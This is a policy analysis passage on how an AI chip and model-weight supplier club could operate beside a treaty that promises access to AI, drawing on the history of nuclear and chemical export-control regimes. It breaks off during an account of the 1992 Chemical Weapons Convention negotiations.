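# Designing an AI compute supplier club to operate beside a treaty that promises access to AI

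## Why can a supplier club conflict with a treaty that promises access?

A supplier club is an informal group of exporting states that coordinate their controls on a sensitive technology. The members agree on which items to control and when to refuse a sale, and each applies the agreement through its own law. Governments have formed such clubs for nuclear technology, chemical and biological materials, missiles and conventional arms. Treaties open to every state also cover some of these technologies. In two of these treaties, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, the parties promised to share the peaceful uses of the technology they were restricting. This is an access promise, and the treaty article that states it and its conditions is the access clause.

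A supplier club can conflict with a treaty that promises access when both cover the same goods. A state joins the treaty, gives up the weapon, lets inspectors in, and then tries to buy equipment for a purpose the treaty allows. Officials in the seller's government decide whether to approve the sale, using guidelines that a few dozen supplier governments agreed on in meetings the buyer could not attend. If they refuse, the buyer may have nobody to appeal to, even though it has kept its side of the treaty. The same could happen in AI, where a handful of countries make the advanced chips and most of the rest want to use them.

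### Licences, clubs and treaties

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most trade needs none, but an exporter must apply for one to sell anything on the government's control list, which is published and defines items by technical thresholds. The application states what is being sold, to whom and for what use. Officials look into the buyer and the stated use, then approve the sale, approve it with conditions (no resale, for instance) or refuse it, which they call a denial. AI chips already go through this process. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced one that China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

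Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that international law obliges states to regulate trade in military items and in "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods that could also serve a weapons programme. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is one source of this duty. But each state may decide what its own controls contain, which gives suppliers a reason to form a club. If one government refuses a sale and its neighbour approves the same sale a month later, the first government's exporters lose the business and the buyer still gets the goods.

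The four main clubs are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975), the Australia Group for chemical and biological items (1985), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related goods (1996). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* notes that all four are based on informal agreements, hold regular meetings, keep guidelines and control lists, exchange information and decide by consensus. Members also tell each other which licences they have denied, according to Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual use export controls*, so one government's refusal can alert the others to the same buyer.

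Club decisions are not legally binding. They take effect when members write them into their national rules, as the Pentagon's export-control office explains in DTSA's *Multilateral Export Control and Non-Proliferation Regimes*. Even then, each member decides for itself whether to approve a given sale. A witness before Canada's parliament, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, described the clubs' standards as baseline benchmarks whose interpretation is "ultimately a function of sovereignty", with ministers keeping considerable discretion. Two members can therefore apply the same guideline to the same buyer and reach opposite decisions.

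Unlike a supplier club, a treaty legally binds every state that ratifies it. Any state may join the NPT, and a majority of its parties can call a conference every five years to review how it is working. A club's members, by contrast, choose who else gets in. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 2000s and applied to the other three clubs, but those applications stalled because members still had doubts about its record on proliferation. Clubs also decide by consensus, which gives each member a veto. Russia has used its veto to block new entries on the control lists of the three clubs it belongs to. SIPRI's researchers call this arguably the most significant challenge the clubs now face.

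Some supplier clubs have no access treaty to comply with. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. They had not promised the Soviet Union access to anything, so CoCom could be as selective and secretive as they liked, and it kept its operations largely out of public view. Later clubs worked more openly, admitted a wider group of states and named no target countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*.

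### The bargain in the treaties

The NPT is the plainest example of the bargain. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. In return, Article IV preserves their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and commits all parties to facilitating "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of developing regions.

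The CWC repeats much of this wording and adds a rule about trade. In *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*, the parties agree not to maintain among themselves any restrictions, "including those in any international agreements", that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention and would impede peaceful trade in chemicals. They also agree to review their existing trade regulations to make them consistent with the convention's purpose.

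In this kind of treaty, states accept limits and inspection in return for access. They also gain when their neighbours accept the same limits. But for a country that had no serious prospect of building the weapon, access is the benefit that has a visible cash value and that its diplomats can point to at home.

Neither treaty promises any particular sale. The phrase "the fullest possible exchange" doesn't specify who decides what is possible, and most of the quarrel between suppliers and buyers is over that question.

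### Carrying out the treaty, or taking it back

Suppliers argue that a club is how they comply with the treaty. The OPCW, which implements the CWC, points out that Article I forbids any party to assist another in making chemical weapons, and calls the task of upholding the ban while promoting trade "a very delicate balancing-act". A government cannot honour a duty not to assist if its companies can export without permission, so it needs a licensing system. Suppliers also need to share information if they are to apply the duty in the same way. Article III of the NPT is more explicit. It forbids every party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards, so someone has to decide which equipment counts as specially designed.

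Buyers start from the same articles. They say the treaty already provides inspection to detect cheating. For the items Article III covers, the NPT sets only safeguards as a condition of supply, so a supplier that refuses a buyer who has accepted safeguards is adding its own condition, in a forum where the buyer has no voice. Buyers can also cite the CWC, whose parties may not use the convention as grounds for measures that it neither provides for nor permits. A supplier therefore cannot defend a control merely by saying that it serves the treaty's aims.

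Inspectors mostly see what a state declares, and much of the equipment useful for a weapons programme is ordinary industrial machinery that Article III of the NPT does not mention. A supplier with intelligence about a hidden programme would therefore be reckless to sell just because the last inspection went well. But the duty not to assist is narrower than suppliers sometimes suggest. In the NPT it falls only on the states that have nuclear weapons. More importantly, it justifies only refusals that keep a buyer away from the weapon.

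Suppliers often have other reasons for refusing sales. SIPRI's researchers write that the United States has restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China since 2018 both to hold back China's military and to preserve American technological leadership, and that the Trump administration has since used export controls as leverage in trade talks. Under a treaty with an access clause, the military purpose might well be defensible, but it is hard to see how the other two could be. A buyer who is refused usually cannot tell which purpose was behind the decision, and this uncertainty causes much of the harm because any refusal can then look like protectionism.

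It is less clear how many buyers feel this way. India and Mexico were at first sceptical of the clubs because they thought the clubs were preventing transfers of advanced technology, but both later sought and gained membership of one or more. They may have come to think better of the clubs, or they may equally have wanted to take part in the decisions.

### What an AI club would control

One of the two things an AI club would control is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips installed by the thousand in data centres. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), finds that most proposals for an AI treaty would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. It quotes an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that authorities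 can find a large data centre, sellers can withhold chips from a customer, and both can count the chips. These properties make chips the obvious target for a club. But the treaty's limit and its access promise would both apply to the same chips, since chips that can train a dangerous model can also train one that reads X-rays. Customers can also rent computing power in another country without importing anything, so a rule that covered only shipments would miss this. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict China's access to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent capacity, AsiaOne reported.

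The other is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model without the developer's involvement. Scholefield and colleagues note that an attacker who got hold of the weights could remove a model's safety filters or train it further for harmful ends. A government can license the transfer of weights and require the recipient to guard them well, but it permanently loses control if they leak or the developer publishes them. Clare, Manning and Dennis write in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly released models hundreds of millions of times. A club could therefore control only the weights that developers still keep private.

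How much a supplier club would conflict with the treaty depends on what the treaty means by "access". Clare and colleagues distinguish sharing the resources for building AI, such as compute and training, from sharing the use of finished systems and from sharing the money that AI earns. A club that refused to supply chips and model weights could still be compatible with a promise of the last two, because a country can use a model over the internet while the model stays in someone else's data centre. Remote use is a poor substitute for a government that wants to build its own AI industry, and it is insecure because a small number of providers can restrict or withdraw access. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from T7, the think-tank network that advises the G7, warns of this risk and suggests binding access rights and continuity clauses among the remedies. Treaty drafters could reduce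 the conflict by promising less, but they would then have less to offer the states they want to sign.

This conflict is still hypothetical, because as of early December 2026 no treaty combines limits on frontier AI (the most capable models) with a promise of access. The first legally binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that states should explore the idea of a framework convention on AI safeguards, and that a durable approach must give every state a meaningful stake, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). President Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger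 AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments only to "begin discussions" on a risk-management framework (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants the framework within a year. Participants at the same summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Both halves of the bargain, risk management and access, have therefore been proposed, but no government has yet had to write them into one text.

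### Three tests for a design

Neither the treaty nor the club exists yet, so the question is how to design them to work together. Any design has to pass three tests.

Denying a sale stops a dangerous transfer only if the buyer cannot get an equivalent from another club member, buy one from a supplier outside the club, rent one or steal one. A long list of denials is therefore weak evidence that the club is working, unless we also have some idea of what the refused buyers did next.

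A supplier club undermines the treaty's promise if a party in good standing can't get what the access clause describes within a reasonable time and on terms it can afford. Approval rates can make a club look more open than it is, because buyers who expect a refusal don't apply and sellers may drop a customer to avoid the paperwork.

To check that suppliers are following both the club's controls and the treaty's promise of access, a treaty party outside the club would need to see the control list, the grounds on which members grant or refuse licences, and enough detail about actual decisions to tell a security refusal from a commercial one. Suppliers have a fair reason to withhold some of this, because a full explanation of a denial may show a smuggler which part of the scheme officials had noticed. But if suppliers publish nothing, they cannot show that they have kept the promise of access,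 even when they have.

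## What happened when nuclear supplier clubs operated beside the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Articles III.2 and IV of the NPT are in tension. Article III.2, the safeguards rule for exports, requires a supplier to delay a sale until the buyer accepts inspection. Article IV promises "the fullest possible exchange", which gives a buyer that has accepted inspection a reason to object to any further obstacle.

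The drafters seem to have noticed the problem. In the treaty text published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, Article III.3 requires safeguards to comply with Article IV and avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development. But that paragraph is about inspection and doesn't mention export licences, and no article lists the grounds on which a supplier may refuse a buyer whose safeguards are in order. Two supplier clubs have operated in this gap since the 1970s. The Zangger Committee interprets Article III.2, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) also sets conditions that the treaty does not contain.

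### A list that interprets the treaty

The NPT's negotiators never defined the "especially designed or prepared" equipment that Article III.2 covers. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states that sold nuclear goods, or expected to, met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. They wanted a shared definition and common terms of sale, so that none of them could win business by asking for weaker safeguards. They kept the group informal and its decisions non-binding, according to the Zangger Committee's *History*.

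In 1972 they settled on two memoranda. One covers nuclear material (uranium, thorium and plutonium). The other covers equipment, including reactors, enrichment plants (which concentrate the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction) and reprocessing plants (which extract plutonium from used fuel). Most members wrote to the IAEA, which published the texts in September 1974 as information circular INFCIRC/209. Officials call the memoranda the trigger list because exporting anything on the list triggers a requirement for safeguards.

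The Zangger Committee's terms require a buyer outside the treaty to promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosives, to accept IAEA safeguards on what it receives and produces, and not to re-export the goods to another country outside the treaty that refuses safeguards. The committee asks almost nothing of a buyer inside the treaty. In a working paper for the 2026 Review Conference, it explained that its terms concern treaty parties only when they re-export listed goods (Zangger Committee, 2026).

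Treaty parties therefore had little to resent, and they mostly supported the list at their review conferences, held every five years. In 1975 they welcomed the suppliers' insistence on a promise not to divert the goods to weapons. In 1985 they agreed that improvements to the list should take account of advances in technology. A committee of the 1990 conference urged all states to adopt the Zangger Committee's requirements, but it also asked the Zangger Committee to make sure that these did not hamper parties buying listed items for peaceful nuclear energy.

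The group now has 39 members, all NPT parties, and has kept to its original job. It has added detail on enrichment equipment as the technology changed. It has also removed controls. In November 2025, for example, it clarified that the heavy water entry applies only to sales for nuclear reactors.

### A club that goes further

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that a state could misuse technology it had obtained for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven suppliers (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Other governments joined them, and the group included some states that were not NPT parties. In 1978 the IAEA published the group's guidelines as INFCIRC/254. The guidelines included the Zangger list and added rules on guarding nuclear material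 and passing it to third countries, as VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* summarises. The NSG was then inactive until 1991.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) revived after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT party. Iraq had bought industrial items that no nuclear list covered and used them to build equipment that was on the trigger list. According to the NSG's history of itself, which appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), members meeting in Warsaw in 1992 created a second list, for dual-use goods. They also agreed to tell each other when they refused to sell such goods, and not to approve a sale that another member had refused without first consulting that member (the "no-undercut" rule).

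The Warsaw meeting also made full-scope safeguards a condition for supplying trigger-list items to any state without nuclear weapons. These safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. The Zangger Committee asks countries outside the treaty only for safeguards on what they buy and what they make with it.

Members later gave themselves more room to refuse. Since 1994 they are supposed to refuse a transfer unless satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer meets every other condition. In 2004 they added a catch-all control, which lets governments block exports of unlisted items that may be intended for a weapons programme. In 2005 they made effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for nuclear supply.

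| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Interprets Article III.2 | Sets its own conditions of supply |
| Lists | Trigger list | Trigger list and dual-use list |
| Safeguards for a buyer outside the treaty | On the goods and the material made with them | On all nuclear activities since 1992, except for India |
| Grounds for refusing a treaty party | None of its own | The supplier's judgement that the sale could aid proliferation, among others |
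| Members | 39, all treaty parties | 48 |

### How much do suppliers refuse?

At NPT meetings, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states that negotiates jointly in disarmament forums, regularly objects to the clubs. Its broadest complaint is about "undue restrictions", which its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) on peaceful uses blames partly on "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". The statement also asks the treaty's parties to reject "any restrictions" on exchanging what peaceful nuclear energy requires.

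"Any" is too broad, because these states accepted Article III.2, which is itself a restriction. Suppliers have also overreached. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports an American argument that Article IV gives no unconditional right and that the supplier should assess whether a transfer fits the treaty's aims. The first point is sound, but the second makes the supplier the sole judge of whether it is keeping its own promise. In 2004 France argued that the right of access covers only non-sensitive items, but conceded that the NSG might need to review its rules on those items to avoid "unduly stringent" ones.

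Whether the restrictions are undue in practice depends on what suppliers refuse. The NSG states that few NPT parties have been refused listed items, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If so, the movement's complaint is mostly wrong on the facts. But outsiders cannot check the claim because, as Maletta and colleagues point out, the NSG does not collect or publish data on approvals and denials, even though its members notify each other of individual refusals.

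The European Union reports that its members issued 813 denials for dual-use exports in 2022, and that the denied exports were worth 0.04 per cent of all goods the EU exported. A nuclear buyer can learn very little from these figures, because the count covers every kind of dual-use item and the percentage is of all exports, most of which never needed a licence. Useful figures would be the share of applications for nuclear-related exports to NPT parties that suppliers refused, and how long the approved ones took.

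Research on nuclear power gives the suppliers better support. Several studies attribute the success or failure of national programmes to domestic politics and economics, and to shocks such as nuclear accidents, and tend not to highlight export controls. Recent trade data also show that countries that adopt export controls do more high-technology trade, although countries that already do a lot of it have more reason to adopt controls. So the clubs seem unlikely to have kept many treaty members from building nuclear power stations. The studies provide much less evidence about the effect on a factory that wants a dual-use machine tool, or a government that wants its own enrichment plant.

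### Rules made without the buyers

Some developing states call the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) a "cartel". Working papers from the Non-Aligned Movement argue that proliferation concerns belong in "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements", which an invitation-only club cannot provide. In its history in the NPT Briefing Book, the NSG acknowledges that non-members took no part in setting the guidelines and says it understands their concern.

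It replies first that each government still decides its own licence applications, which is true but doesn't help a buyer whose suppliers all work from the same guidelines. Its second and better reply is that most members import nuclear goods themselves and must give the same assurances as anyone else, so they have some reason to keep the rules tolerable. Even so, the first factor members consider in an applicant is whether it can supply listed goods or serves as a transit country for them, so a country that only buys is a poor candidate even if its record is good.

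Some NSG members have themselves objected to export controls. China, a member, sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 criticising export controls for unduly restricting peaceful trade. The votes in favour rose from 78 to 94 to 105, with 53 against each time. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and South Africa, also NSG members, voted for all three, and Brazil voted for the last one shortly after chairing the group. These votes are weak evidence of discontent over nuclear trade, because Maletta and colleagues write that many see China's anger at American controls on semiconductors and other technology as the real reason for the resolutions.

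They also defend having a small group write the lists. A UN body would presumably work by consensus too, and with far more members it would be even slower to keep up with technology. Many governments couldn't do the technical work alone. According to the NSG's chair, 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists by 2015. These are good reasons to let specialists draft the lists, but they don't explain why buyers should be unable to comment before the specialists finish.

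At the 1995 conference that extended the NPT indefinitely, treaty parties called for transparency in nuclear export controls "within the framework of dialogue and cooperation among all interested States party" (paragraph 17 of the decision on principles and objectives). A working group at the conference went further, in a text that reached only informal consensus. The text would have given buyers some part in writing the rules, because it called for wider participation in consultations on "the formulation and review" of guidelines that implement Article III.2.

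The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) mostly offered explanations of its rules. It set up a working group on transparency in 1996, held international seminars on export controls in October 1997 and April 1999, and opened a public website in 2002. Today it publishes its guidelines and lists, with a short reason for each change, and its chairs travel to explain them. It keeps its discussions confidential and doesn't publish export refusals. The NSG says confidentiality allows frank discussion and makes consensus easier. It held the seminars after it had set the rules, and it doesn't credit them with changing any. Since 2022 its members have several times failed to agree even on the public statement that normally follows their annual meeting.

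### Conditions added after signature

The Non-Aligned Movement also objects that suppliers keep adding conditions for access. Its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) on safeguards calls full-scope agreements "the universal standard for verification". On this view, a party with such an agreement has done what is required of it, and any further restriction on selling to it is inconsistent with the treaty's "letter and spirit".

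The 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards is a poor example of such a condition. A committee of NPT parties had recommended it in 1990, and the whole conference endorsed it in 1995. Treaty parties without nuclear weapons already had to accept those safeguards under Article III.1, so the rule added a requirement only for states outside the treaty.

Buyers have a stronger case over the additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997, almost thirty years after states began signing the NPT. By the end of 2024, 182 states had full-scope safeguards agreements, and 142 of them also had a protocol in force. The other 40 were not breaching the treaty by going without one. But the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of suppliers that includes Australia, Canada and Sweden, argues that new nuclear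 supply should require a protocol as well as full-scope safeguards. The NSG's guidelines are less strict and mention the protocol only for enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Suppliers have a serious reason for wanting countries to adopt the Additional Protocol. Without it, the IAEA can't confirm that a country has no nuclear material beyond what it declares, and Iraq ran its secret nuclear programme while it was a party to the treaty. Egypt rejects the protocol as a condition for cooperation. Brazil has called it an unnecessary burden on states without nuclear weapons when nuclear-armed states have done too little to disarm. Brazil's argument is about fairness and doesn't address the detection problem.

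Suppliers had little prospect of amending the treaty itself. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board. Suppliers could add a condition to their guidelines by agreeing among themselves, so they used the guidelines instead. As a result, states that had accepted the treaty's terms faced additional conditions when they tried to buy.

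### The exemption for India

India never joined the NPT, and it could not have joined as a nuclear-weapon state because the treaty reserves that status for countries that exploded a device before 1967. India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan also tested that month. NSG members met that October and reaffirmed their guidelines. The 1992 rule barred members from making new sales of trigger-list goods to India because some of its nuclear activities were outside safeguards.

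The United States and India issued a joint statement in July 2005 that opened the way to civil nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group considered how to respond until September 2008, when it adopted a policy statement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/734. The policy statement waived the requirement for full-scope safeguards for India, so India could keep its military facilities closed to inspectors. Members may sell India both trigger-list and dual-use items for peaceful use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, if the sale meets all the other guidelines.

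In return, the NSG took note of a series of Indian steps and promises:

- India took steps to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from the rest and concluded a safeguards agreement for them, which the IAEA's board approved.
- It committed itself to an additional protocol to that agreement.
- It promised to support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, to strengthen its export controls and to follow the NSG's guidelines.
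- It said it would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons.

NSG members also agreed to report the trigger-list transfers they approved and to consult regularly on how the policy was working. The NSG says they have done both at every regular meeting since.

The exemption brought some benefits. India opened civilian facilities to inspection and agreed to control exports from its large nuclear industry. Sixteen years of refusing to sell had not persuaded India to disarm, so suppliers could reasonably doubt that continuing to refuse would work. But India did not have to give up its weapons or join the treaty, and it could end its voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing at any time.

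For treaty members without nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exemption for India looked like a reward for staying out of the treaty. They had renounced nuclear weapons and opened all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspection, and in exchange they could buy reactors. India had done neither and could now buy the same reactors. In 1995 the treaty's parties had also agreed that new nuclear supply should require both full-scope safeguards and a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. The NSG set that principle aside at a meeting that most of those parties could not attend. Any NSG member could have vetoed the exemption, and many members were treaty parties without nuclear weapons.

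In 2026 the movement was still objecting to nuclear supply to states outside the treaty. It named no country, and when it complained that outsiders were getting help to develop weapons, it may have meant Israel as much as India. It called for the "total and complete prohibition, as stipulated in the Treaty" of transfers to outsiders whose facilities are not under safeguards. The treaty contains no such prohibition. Article III.2 allows sales to outsiders under safeguards, and the Zangger Committee reads it as requiring inspection only of the goods and the material made with them. The NSG's exemption appears to be consistent with that reading, because the goods may go only to inspected facilities.

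So in 2008 the NSG made an exception to its own rule, which was stricter than the treaty, and probably did not breach the treaty itself. The treaty's members had come to rely on that rule, however. This complicates the movement's general case against the clubs, because here the movement wanted suppliers to keep a condition that goes beyond the treaty text. Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, complains that India gets special treatment. Pakistan has declared that it will follow the NSG's guidelines, but such a declaration confers no rights, and Pakistan has no exemption.

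### Article IV at the 2026 Review Conference

The dispute had barely changed when the parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. On 4 May the Non-Aligned Movement claimed that every state has a sovereign right to "the full national fuel cycle", which includes enrichment, the technology that suppliers are most reluctant to sell. Iran had made the same claim shortly before the conference. Its Foreign Ministry's *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026) accused a group of states of trying to "demonise" parts of the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The Zangger Committee's members argued in a paper they submitted that export controls help to keep nuclear trade peaceful.

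The movement also raised a newer worry, about small modular reactors, which manufacturers build in factories and assemble on site. It asked that their arrival not "hamper, condition, or redefine" access to nuclear energy or create new benchmarks that would disadvantage developing countries. After the argument over the additional protocol, buyers would understandably expect a new technology to come with new conditions.

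Access was also linked to disarmament. IPS reported that on the last day of the conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that other countries would keep their non-proliferation obligations if the nuclear-weapon states did not disarm. Better export rules would not settle that complaint. There were also more calls for a stronger review process, with more accountability and transparency about how countries carry out their commitments.

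### What the treaty anchor achieved

The Zangger Committee has faced fewer difficulties than the NSG, partly because its work is tied to Article III.2. Under that article, members can judge each proposed entry by whether the item is especially designed or prepared for handling or producing nuclear material. A government that wanted to add something for commercial reasons would have to show that it met this test. For its dual-use list, the NSG asks only whether an item is "significant" and "controllable", which leaves much more to judgement.

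Basing the list on Article III.2 also let treaty parties support it without approving of the group that wrote it. The agreed documents of 1975 and 1985 endorse the work without naming the committee. Because Article III.2 binds every treaty party, a government outside the club can use the list to carry out a duty it already has.

But the committee also asks almost nothing of treaty members, so they might have objected just as little to an equally mild list with no basis in the treaty. Testing whether the treaty basis matters would require a treaty-based list that regularly led suppliers to refuse exports to treaty parties, and the NPT provides no example.

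Even with this advantage, the committee still faced the argument over who writes the rules. Its members exchange their export figures in confidence, and it describes its outreach as technical, with no "political dialogue". In 2000 the treaty's parties could not agree on a text that mentioned the committee by name. Much of the technical work on the trigger list has since moved from the committee to the NSG, even though the committee has the clearer basis in the treaty.

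Article III.2 also does not cover dual-use goods. Iraq had exploited that gap, and suppliers closed it with a control list that has no basis in the article. That list is the closer precedent for AI chips, which are also dual-use. An AI treaty could name chips in an article, which would give a club's control list a legal basis. But the club would then have to decide when to refuse a treaty member that has accepted inspection, which the Zangger Committee has never had to do.

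## What happened when the Australia Group operated beside the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Australia Group has had to decide whether to restrict sales to parties to its treaty, a decision the Zangger Committee never faced. Australia Group members control ordinary industrial chemicals and equipment, and nearly every country that might buy them has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and accepted its inspections. Members still require a licence for these sales and can refuse one. The CWC's access clause, Article XI, is also stronger than the NPT's because it deals with trade restrictions directly.

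### How the club began

In 1984 a UN mission found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, in violation of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Iraq had obtained many of the materials through legitimate trade, including precursors, the chemicals used to make weapon agents. Most precursors also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction.

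Several governments began requiring export licences for such chemicals in April 1984. Their rules differed, and buyers tried to exploit this, according to an anniversary booklet from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls, *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005). Australia proposed that these governments harmonise their controls, and fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985.

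The early controls did not stop Libya from building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta with help from a network of western suppliers. The members tightened their rules after the affair came to light in the late 1980s, as Brockmann recounts in *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), a study for the EU's network of disarmament institutes. In 1991 they added biological organisms and dual-use equipment. They also agreed to control all 50 precursors then on their list wherever the buyer was, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. The precursor list had grown to 63 chemicals by 2005 and now has more than 89. Four other lists cover chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens.

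The Group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, with Australia as permanent chair. It works like the other clubs, by consensus and without legal obligations, and it has a no-undercut rule. Neither Russia nor China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, has ever belonged, so a buyer whom every member refuses may still find a seller.

Under the Group's guidelines, a government should refuse a sale if it judges that the buyer intends the item for a chemical or biological weapon, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. It should base this judgment on "all available, persuasive information", including the buyer's past purchases, the export controls in the buyer's country and the treaties that apply to that country. Joining the CWC can help a country's case, but the supplying government still decides.

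### The convention's own trade rules

The CWC sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, and its verification annex sets trade rules for each schedule. Schedule 1 contains weapon agents such as sarin, with a few close precursors, and these have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, including thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics.

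| Goods | Sale to a CWC party | Sale to a country outside the CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes | Banned |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | Allowed for peaceful purposes | Banned since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | Allowed for peaceful purposes | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the end use |
| Items on the Australia Group's lists | Members require a licence | Members require a licence, and the bans above still apply |

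Joining the convention brings a trade benefit. A country that stayed out lost its legal supply of Schedule 2 chemicals three years after the convention entered into force, and its government had to vouch for every purchase of a Schedule 3 chemical. The benefit is fairly small, because most of the chemical trade doesn't involve scheduled chemicals. But it depends only on membership, so a new party doesn't have to persuade anyone that it deserves better treatment than an outsider.

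The Australia Group's guidelines apply to transfers to "any destination", whether or not the country has joined the convention. They also cover equipment, such as corrosion-resistant reactors, and chemicals that appear in none of the convention's schedules, such as sodium cyanide, which mining companies use to extract gold. A mining company in a country that has joined the convention may therefore need a foreign government's approval for a purchase even though the convention has no specific trade rule for it.

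This overlap grew as more countries joined the convention. It had 192 parties by 2017 (Australia Group, 2017), and the few countries still outside include Egypt, Israel and North Korea. The convention's trade penalties for non-parties now affect few countries, and almost every foreign sale that the Group's members license goes to a treaty party.

### Two readings of Article XI

Article XI rules out a restriction between parties only if it both impedes peaceful trade and is incompatible with the convention. Everyone can agree that a refused licence impedes trade, so the dispute is about whether the refusal is compatible with the convention.

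During the negotiations, non-aligned states argued that Article XI would forbid barriers to trade in chemicals. The Group's members replied that their controls were consistent with the convention and helped implement it. They have a better textual argument than nuclear suppliers have under the NPT, because the duty in Article I not to assist a weapons programme binds every party. Article VI also requires each party to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are transferred only for permitted purposes.

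Neither side's reading of Article XI works in its strongest form. If the article ruled out every licence requirement between parties, no government could carry out Article I. But if a government could satisfy Article XI just by giving a security reason, the article would rule out almost nothing. Article XI also requires parties to review their trade regulations, which suggests that the drafters expected some of those regulations to change.

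The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which states began signing in 1972, contains a looser promise. Under Article X, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biological agents. They must also avoid hampering each other's economic or technological development when they implement the convention. The article has no equivalent of the CWC's rule against incompatible restrictions. More importantly, the BWC has no inspectors, so a supplier has no outside evidence that a buyer is complying. This strengthens the case for export controls, but it also means that an honest buyer cannot prove its compliance.

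States tried to fill that gap in the 1990s by negotiating a verification protocol for the BWC. The Group had recently begun to control biological items, and its controls became a major dispute in the talks, which collapsed in 2001. Brockmann finds that the atmosphere became more cooperative in the early 2000s, though states still argue about export controls under Article X.

### The statement of August 1992

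By the summer of 1992, negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had a nearly final text of the CWC, but they needed consensus to adopt it. On 6 August, the day before the talks were due to finish, Britain, Canada, Finland and Romania said they could accept the text, although Britain, Canada and Finland had serious complaints about its inspection rules. Other states still wanted changes. Cuba and Peru had each suggested some, and Canada's ambassador asked why the proposed amendments were still being considered.

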